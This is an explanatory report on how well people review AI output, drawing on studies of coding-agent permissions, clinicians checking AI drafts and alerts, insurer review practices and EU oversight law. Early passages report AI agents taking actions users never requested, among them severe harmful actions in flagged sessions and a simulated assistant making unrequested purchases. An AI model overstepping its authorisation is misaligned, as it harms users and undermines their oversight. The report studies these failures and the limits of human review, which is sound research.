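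Anthropic also has data from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the model checker. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have used the two modes for different kinds of task. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, which a model graded, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

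### Plans and plain descriptions

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% alone would be weak evidence, for the reason given above. The contrast with plans is more informative because the same people are using the same tool, and it suggests that they do scrutinise decisions that are fewer and more meaningful. A plan arrives before the work starts, in ordinary language, and the user probably has an opinion about it. But people may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they noticed a danger. Someone would have to plant dangerous steps in plans to find out whether users catch more of them there than in permission requests.

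Many users have stopped answering individual approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had created a standing permission for some commands, and nearly all of these permissions were broad enough to cover almost anything the agent might run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. In practice, the alternative to a model checker was therefore often no review.

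In a study with simpler decisions, people did much better than the testers. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, taking about eight seconds per decision.

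The task was easier than reviewing computer commands because each request described the consequence in plain language, there were only 18 requests, and 39% of them were overreach, which gave participants regular reasons to refuse. The prevalence effect suggests that participants would have caught a smaller share if only one action in 1,000 had been out of bounds. Some of the overreach was fairly harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the overreach.

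Reducing the number of requests did not by itself make people more careful. In another group, 35 participants set a rule for each type of action before the day began, choosing whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask or was forbidden to act. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then received 11 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Part of this gap arises because people who objected strongly to an action could ban it in advance and were never asked about it. But even counting those automatic blocks, the group stopped only about 40% of all overreach. Yan also added some participants to this group without random assignment. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so reviewers' sense of control may be a poor guide to how much overreach they catch.

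### AI-drafted messages to patients

A clinician reviewing AI output has more training than these participants and is responsible for a real patient, so the software results apply only loosely to clinics. The closest medical equivalent to a planted command is in Biro and colleagues' experiment with AI-drafted messages, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a study in which researchers asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 draft replies to patients. Four drafts contained an error. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of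 the 20 physicians noticed the error.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected all of them. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of all the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. They had read the draft and found something to improve, so they were not rubber-stamping in the crudest sense. Hospitals can't assume that a draft is safe because a clinician edited it. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that researchers often measure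 the use of AI drafts by how much clinicians change them.

Because all 20 physicians worked from drafts, the study can't show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing from scratch. It was also a small simulation in which 22% of the drafts were faulty. Serious errors may be rarer in real drafts, which could make them harder to catch.

In everyday practice, clinicians reject or ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. This suggests that clinicians don't simply send whatever the AI writes. It doesn't show what share of mistakes they catch, though, because they may discard one draft for its tone or length and then send another that reads well but contains a mistake.

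### Drug-safety alerts

With drug-safety alerts, software checks the clinician's work rather than the reverse. It warns when a prescription involves an allergy, a dangerous combination or an excessive dose, and clinicians get into the habit of dismissing the warnings. Clinicians have dealt with these alerts for many years, so there is far more evidence on them than on AI advice.

A review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. When experts re-examined the overrides, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. An override can be appropriate if, for example, the patient already tolerates the drug or the doctor has decided that its benefits justify the risk.

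Two studies show that the override rate alone is a poor measure of how often clinicians wrongly dismiss alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians in Boston-area practices overrode about 60% of drug-interaction alerts, and 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, but only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate. If those samples were representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts in the first study and 55% in the second. The samples probably were not fully representative, since the first study sampled only the clinicians with the highest override rates. Still, the override rate was 18 percentage points higher in the second study, while the estimated share of wrongly dismissed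 alerts was almost three times as high.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated the causes of alert fatigue among 112 clinicians at health centres for low-income patients in and around New York. These centres are closer to an understaffed clinic than the teaching hospitals in most research are. Over three and a half years, the software issued about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and diabetes tests, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

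Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and when the health centres introduced new reminders, acceptance did not decline over the following months.

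So tiredness may not be the main cause. Repeated reminders often concern something the clinician has already decided, and ignoring them can be sensible. But a clinician who has learned to ignore useless warnings may also ignore a useful one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* makes the same point about allergy alerts, where false alarms can make overriding automatic. However, Ancker's results are only associations. Sicker patients trigger more reminders, and a doctor may not have time to act on all of them in one visit.

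These findings may be compatible with the decline in Anthropic's experiment, because that decline happened within a single session and Ancker's study looked for one over months. People may become less careful during a long run of requests and recover before the next day. For a rural clinic that adopts an AI adviser, Ancker's results suggest that the share of the adviser's messages that are useful could matter more than how busy the clinicians are, although nobody in that study was reviewing AI advice.

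### Insurance denials at Cigna

Sometimes an organisation designs the review so that its experts have almost nothing to examine. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the American health insurer Cigna used an algorithm called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to identify claims for denial on medical grounds. Many states require a doctor to review such claims before the insurer denies them. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records.

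The reviews took about 100 hours in total over the two months. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim. At two minutes per claim, it would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Review time is better evidence of rubber-stamping than an approval rate. A high approval rate may only mean that the algorithm's recommendations are good, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Review time does not show how many of the denials were wrong, however.

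Doctors who do read the files may face pressure to stop. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a former Cigna reviewer who caught mistakes in case files prepared by nurses. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction almost certainly prevented a denial. Day said managers put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. The nurses' files were not AI output, but the case shows that a reviewer with time can catch such mistakes and that an employer can discourage careful review.

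Cigna called the original article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the resulting lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. The company has also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, as Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

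The main California lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in 2023 and is still undecided. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of it to proceed, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported. Cigna had argued that its doctors' use of the algorithm met its health plans' requirement that a medical director make the decision. Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He dismissed other claims and did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

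By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides were coordinating witness interviews with those in a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. They proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other policyholders. The last brief on that request would be due in March 2027. An earlier court order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

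### Whether review is only symbolic

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that this safeguard is largely symbolic. Their viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, gives three reasons (summarised in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an algorithm's output. AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale. And a system that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

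The evidence for the first reason is fairly strong. Physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages, and Cigna's reported process left doctors no time to question anything. But "symbolic" is too strong a description of human review in general. Catching a third of dangerous errors is useful if nothing else would catch them, and clinicians in New York declined to use four-fifths of the AI's drafts. The catch rate also varies widely with the task, from 13.6% for computer commands to 59.6% for plainly described everyday actions, so poor review partly results from how designers present the decision.

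The other two reasons are harder to assess, because none of these experiments planted errors that affected some patients more than others. The argument is still plausible. If a tool missed 12% of heart attacks in women and 8% in men, a clinician who saw one patient at a time would have almost no chance of noticing the difference, however carefully they checked. Someone would have to compare results across thousands of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability to shift from individual clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy the tools.

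They also argue that in many low- and middle-income countries, oversight that depends on a person always being available is unrealistic and "possibly risk-enhancing". The shortage of clinicians supports the claim that it is unrealistic. Such oversight would increase risk if the promise of human review led a health ministry or developer to skip other safeguards, such as testing the tool on local patients. To test this, researchers would need to compare clinics that rely on a reviewer with clinics that spend the same money and staff time on those safeguards.

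## When the reviewer knows less than the system

A reviewer with plenty of time can still misjudge AI advice, especially if the system knows more about the subject. The reviewer may accept wrong advice, which planted errors can reveal, or may reject correct advice and do something worse, which is called a wrong override. Wrong overrides matter more as AI improves, because more of the advice a reviewer could reject is correct. Researchers who study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves face a more general form of this problem.

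### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. The reviewer overrides a share f of the right answers, leaving a(1 − f), and corrects a share d of the wrong ones (the catch rate), adding (1 − a)d. So:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Suppose a system answers correctly a fraction a of the time, and a reviewer corrects a fraction d of its errors but changes a fraction f of its right answers to wrong ones. Review then improves accuracy only if (1 − a)d exceeds af.

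Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the system's errors (d = 0.5) and overrides one right answer in 20 (f = 0.05). In 1,000 cases from a system that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer corrects 50 errors and spoils 45 right answers, so accuracy rises to 90.5%. If the system is right 98% of the time, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and spoils 49 right answers, so accuracy falls to 94.1%. Even if the system were perfect, the reviewed output would be right only 95% of the time.

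Review breaks even when the odds that the system is right, a/(1 − a), equal d/f. For this reviewer, those odds are 10 to 1, which is an accuracy of 90.9%. A system that is 98% accurate has odds of 49 to 1, so a reviewer who catches half of its errors improves it only if they override fewer than about 1% of its right answers.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the reviewer of the 98% system prevents ten deaths and orders 49 unnecessary blood tests, the review is clearly worthwhile. Here, review does more good than harm if the average error it corrects is more than 4.9 times as harmful as the average error it introduces.

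The formula also assumes that a reviewer who catches a wrong answer can supply the right one. A less expert reviewer may sense that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one. Rejecting it then helps only if someone else can see the patient. Telling this reviewer to trust the AI less probably won't help much, because they would reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### Accepting wrong advice

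Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested 44 physicians who had been warned about it. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

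Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know each physician's group scored the reasoning. The physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

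These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, since half of the second group's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy on the other three by about 29 points, to around 62%, so physicians still got most of those cases right. Some physicians presumably never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

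The trial had no group working without AI. Part of the gap may therefore exist because correct advice helped the first group, and the trial can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were at that baseline. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often than others do, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

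*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest measurement of how much expertise matters. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so the system was 70% accurate on those 40. The last two columns below apply the formula to the results.

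| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Accuracy when reviewing a 70% system | System accuracy above which review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 72% |

The inexperienced readers would have done better by copying every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones. The very experienced readers did only slightly better than the system. Experience barely changed how often readers departed from a right suggestion (18% to 20% of the time), but it more than doubled how often they corrected a wrong one.

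Review in practice is probably less harmful than it appears from the table. Radiologists often disagree by one step on this kind of scale, so some departures from a correct suggestion would not have affected a patient. The ten correct suggestions at the start also encouraged readers to trust the rest. But the inexperienced group's catch rate is a warning for any clinic that relies on its most junior staff to check a specialist tool.

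A reviewer who suspects an error may still accept the system's output. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision, reassuring the patient, and risking that the algorithm is right.

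Better information about the advice seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Pakistani design with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement came partly from having other models do some of the checking, so it doesn't show that the physicians became better at spotting errors themselves.

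### Rejecting right advice

The best evidence on wrong overrides comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers use AI Consult, a tool that reads their notes during a visit and looks for mistakes. The clinical officer then decides whether the AI is right, and so acts as the reviewer of its advice.

The model may well know more medicine than its reviewers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, describes a similar comparison in Rwanda, in which leading models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. The models' scores fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points when the cases were in Kinyarwanda.

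*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and 103 clinical officers treated them. For 52 of the officers, GPT-4o ran in the background of the records system and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The other 51 used the same system without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

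Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585.

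The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, because the researchers designed it on the assumption that the AI would halve the failure rate. The trial's estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A co-author said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

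The trial is more informative about how clinicians treated the advice. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

Clinicians ignored 232 of the 1,000 alerts. Only 82 of the 1,000 were neutral or worse, so at least 150 of the ignored alerts were sound. That is a wrong-override rate of at least 16% (150 of 918 sound alerts), three times the 5% in the example above. Even if the ignored alerts included all 82 doubtful ones, clinicians ignored more sound alerts than doubtful ones.

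Most of the unjustified responses, however, at least 484 of 716, came from clinicians who had partly or fully followed the alert rather than rejecting it outright. For example, a clinician might add the test that the AI proposed but keep the unnecessary antibiotic. Surveys that record only whether clinicians accept or reject AI advice would miss such cases.

The 71.6% may be too high, because the panel judged from written records. A clinician who had a good reason to ignore an alert, such as a drug being out of stock or something the patient said, may not have written it down.

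An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured both kinds of mistake among the same clinicians. Physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. The model made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians acted on it at least partly in 67 of them (58%). They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, which, read literally, means that they preferred bad advice to good.

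A simpler explanation is that reluctance to change one's mind could lead clinicians both to follow bad advice and to ignore good advice. When the researchers re-examined the harmful recommendations they had classed as major, they found that in most of them the model had failed to object to a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians who "followed" such advice were keeping to their original plan, as were those who ignored good advice. If reluctance explains both mistakes, warning clinicians about automation bias would address only half of the problem.

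#### The earlier, more favourable study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had reported more encouraging results from the same clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

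The two studies' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest. Korom and colleagues counted errors in records, and the later trial also found better records, with 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Neither study found a significant benefit that patients could feel. In Korom and colleagues' follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a real reduction in errors could have little effect on such measures. Another possible explanation is that the AI improved the notes more than the care.

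The ratings are also noisy. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that about 57% of visits without AI contained a treatment error. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only somewhat more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Coaching may explain part of any remaining difference. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion at each clinic and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after the earlier study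 ended, so its comparison group presumably included clinicians who had just spent weeks with AI Consult. That would make the two groups more alike.

Penda's ranking rewards agreement with the AI whether or not the AI is right. This was probably worthwhile because only about 4% of red alerts were unsafe, but the same coaching would teach automation bias if the tool were less accurate.

These results come from urban clinics with laboratories, digital records, regular audits and staff training. Clinicians in remote clinics may have more to gain, because they make more mistakes that an AI could catch. But they may also be less able to act on its advice, because they lack the drug, test or specialist it recommends. The Nairobi results don't show which effect would be larger.

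### AI alone and doctors with AI

If reviewers change more right answers to wrong ones than they correct, then an AI working alone should outperform a doctor using the same AI. Several experiments have found that it does. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians written cases, with or without access to a language model. Access made no significant difference to their scores, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources.

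Doctors now seem to gain more from AI, though they are still less accurate with it than the AI is alone. The Medical Futurist's *5 Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Won’t Replace Physicians* describes a 2026 randomised study in which physicians reached 75% diagnostic accuracy with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with AI, while the AI alone reached 90%.

The formula implies that the doctors must have lost at least 6% to 9% of the system's right answers to bring its accuracy down from 90% to between 82% and 85%, even if they corrected none of its errors. If they corrected half of the errors, they must have lost 11% to 14% of the right answers. But a physician can lose a right answer without rejecting it, by not asking the AI or by describing the case badly. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had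 never used an advanced model before. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that physicians benefit more from AI after training.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint in *JAMA*, argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in the purely cognitive parts of medicine, from taking a history to managing chronic disease. It predicts that people kept in the loop to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (*Medical Economics*, 2026) lists some of the comparisons behind such claims, including simulated examinations in which Google's AMIE outperformed physicians.

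The argument is strong for the tasks in these experiments, and models have improved since most of the experiments took place. It is weaker for a whole consultation, because in a written case someone has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and typed them up accurately. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports that Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, tested 21 models and found them much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes first. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but even a model that reasons perfectly needs somebody or something to collect the facts.

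The choice also depends on what the clinic would do otherwise. In the 2026 study, doctors with AI beat doctors without it by 7 to 10 points. A clinic without AI would gain from adopting it with human review, even if the review reduces the benefit.

### What a less expert reviewer can catch

A clinical officer may have less medical knowledge than the model but can examine the patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. AI Consult could not have heard the murmur, and it could flag the heart rate only because someone had measured it.

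Reviewers with local knowledge can catch other errors, some of which a professor of medicine in Boston might miss. In the 2024 visits, the model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Clinicians interviewed for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) said the tool sometimes recommended drugs that are not available in Kenya, or tests that clinics like theirs rarely do. It mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic, and its advice on fluids for dehydration differed slightly from the national protocol.

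Clinicians can also notice what their notes leave out. The model once wrote that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician had not recorded any check for them. The physicians who examined the 2024 visits thought that 23% of the initial notes needed significant improvement or were totally inadequate, so the model often worked from poor notes. Only the clinician who wrote the note can tell when the advice depends on a fact the note left out.

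The catch rate in the formula is therefore an average over different kinds of error. The same clinical officer might catch nearly every recommendation of an unavailable drug but hardly any subtle misdiagnoses. Clinics could ask reviewers to override the AI only when they can name a fact about the patient or the clinic that it lacked, and otherwise to follow it or ask for help. That should reduce wrong overrides while still catching the errors that local staff are best placed to notice, although none of these studies tested such a rule.

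More training doesn't always make a better reviewer. The 2024 safety study by Agweyu and colleagues discusses a simulation of a Google system in which nurse practitioners and physician associates working with the AI appeared to do better than primary care physicians. The physicians were more confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans but no more accurate. Similarly, some of Penda's clinicians used the 2024 version only for cases they considered difficult, so they got no advice on mistakes they didn't suspect. Penda therefore made the next version run automatically.

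### How expertise erodes and how AI might teach

The catch rate may also fall over time, because clinicians who rely on AI may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. Agweyu and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

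If AI caused the fall, experienced specialists lost a noticeable part of their skill within months. Critics objected that the study was observational and that the centres did many more colonoscopies after they introduced AI, so tired doctors may have missed more growths. The patients in the two periods may also have differed. The result is a good reason to run a randomised study, but it is weak evidence about how much skill doctors lose or whether the loss lasts.

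Later work on language models offers more concerns than measurements. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites viewpoints and surveys warning that fluency encourages trainees to accept a model's answers too early. It also describes experimental evidence that structured help from a model improves diagnoses at the time, though its convenience may lead people to generate fewer ideas of their own. A trainee could therefore look better during supervised shifts but still be a poor reviewer later.

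Young clinicians may also never acquire the skill in the first place. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the "missing junior loop". People become experts partly by doing routine work, and if AI does that work more cheaply, employers stop giving it to juniors. Decades later there are too few experts to check the AI. They model expertise S as a stock that grows with study and practice and decays without them:

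change in S = δ · E^γ · (P + σQ)^(1 − γ) − λS

E is time spent on education, P is time spent doing the work and Q is time spent on simulated practice. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulation is, γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, δ is the speed of learning and λ is the rate at which expertise decays.

In the long run, expertise in this model is proportional to practice raised to the power 1 − γ. If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and nobody uses simulation, halving practice eventually reduces expertise to 71% of its former level, and cutting practice to a tenth reduces it to 32%. With no practice at all, expertise falls to zero, however long people study. This is because the model multiplies study by practice, which Catalini and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Their remedy is realistic simulation, which AI could make much cheaper.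 A trainee in a rural clinic might practise on more simulated cases of meningitis in a week than the clinic sees in years.

How much practice clinicians lose depends on the tool's design. AI Consult gives feedback after the clinical officer has written something down, so the officer still has to take the history and propose a diagnosis. A tool that drafted the whole plan for approval would save more time but take away more practice.

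Some evidence suggests that AI Consult taught its users. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the AI's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Clinicians with the tool were apparently avoiding mistakes before it pointed them out. The same pattern appeared when the researchers looked only at treatment, so better note-taking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the least responsive tenth of clinicians got worse towards the end, and the researchers suspected they had stopped engaging with the tool.

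Clinicians also chose speed over teaching. The tool's 2024 version offered both a long answer, with background and a teaching point, and a summary of at most one paragraph. Eight of the people Obong’o and colleagues interviewed said the tool was useful for learning. Even so, the share of visits in which clinicians used only the long answer fell from 16% in February to 9% in September, while the share in which they used only the summary rose to 58%.

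To find out whether clinicians have learned from an AI or come to depend on it, researchers would have to take it away and see how well the clinicians do without it. Obong'o and colleagues found little research on what happens to care when clinicians lose such a tool. This matters in practice even in Nairobi, where clinicians complained that the internet connection often failed.

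## Legal duties to review and supervision from a distance

Laws on the oversight of medical decisions usually describe who must review them and leave hospitals, insurers or AI companies to find that person. Where clinicians are scarce, the only person available may lack the expertise the law assumes, and someone who has it may be hours away.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients and the AI in many medical devices. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use it, such as hospitals. The last column of the table below is an interpretation of what a clinic would need for each duty to work as intended.

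| Clause | Duty | What a clinic would need |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Someone on duty whenever it runs |
| 14(2) | Aim the oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse | Overseers who know how staff really use the tool |
| 14(3) | Match the safeguards to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting | A provider that has thought about clinics without specialists |
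| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Results from local patients |
| 14(4)(b) | Enable them to stay aware of automation bias | Training, and feedback on missed errors |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable them to interpret the output correctly | Medical knowledge |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable them to disregard, override or reverse the output | Time, and a better alternative |
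| 14(4)(e) | Enable them to stop the system safely | Someone who notices the problem in time |
| 26(2) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Staff to assign |
| 26(5) | Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may pose a risk | Staff who can analyse results |

None of these clauses requires a person to approve each output. A hospital could presumably comply by having a trained person monitor the system and step in when necessary. The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Article 14(5) generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for a diagnosis.

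The overseer doesn't have to be a doctor either. A nurse or clinical officer could qualify if they were competent for the task, but the Act doesn't define how much competence is "necessary". It also doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors the overseer must catch. If a hospital gave a well-trained overseer 15 seconds per output, regulators or courts would have to decide whether that counts as "support". The trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan showed that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

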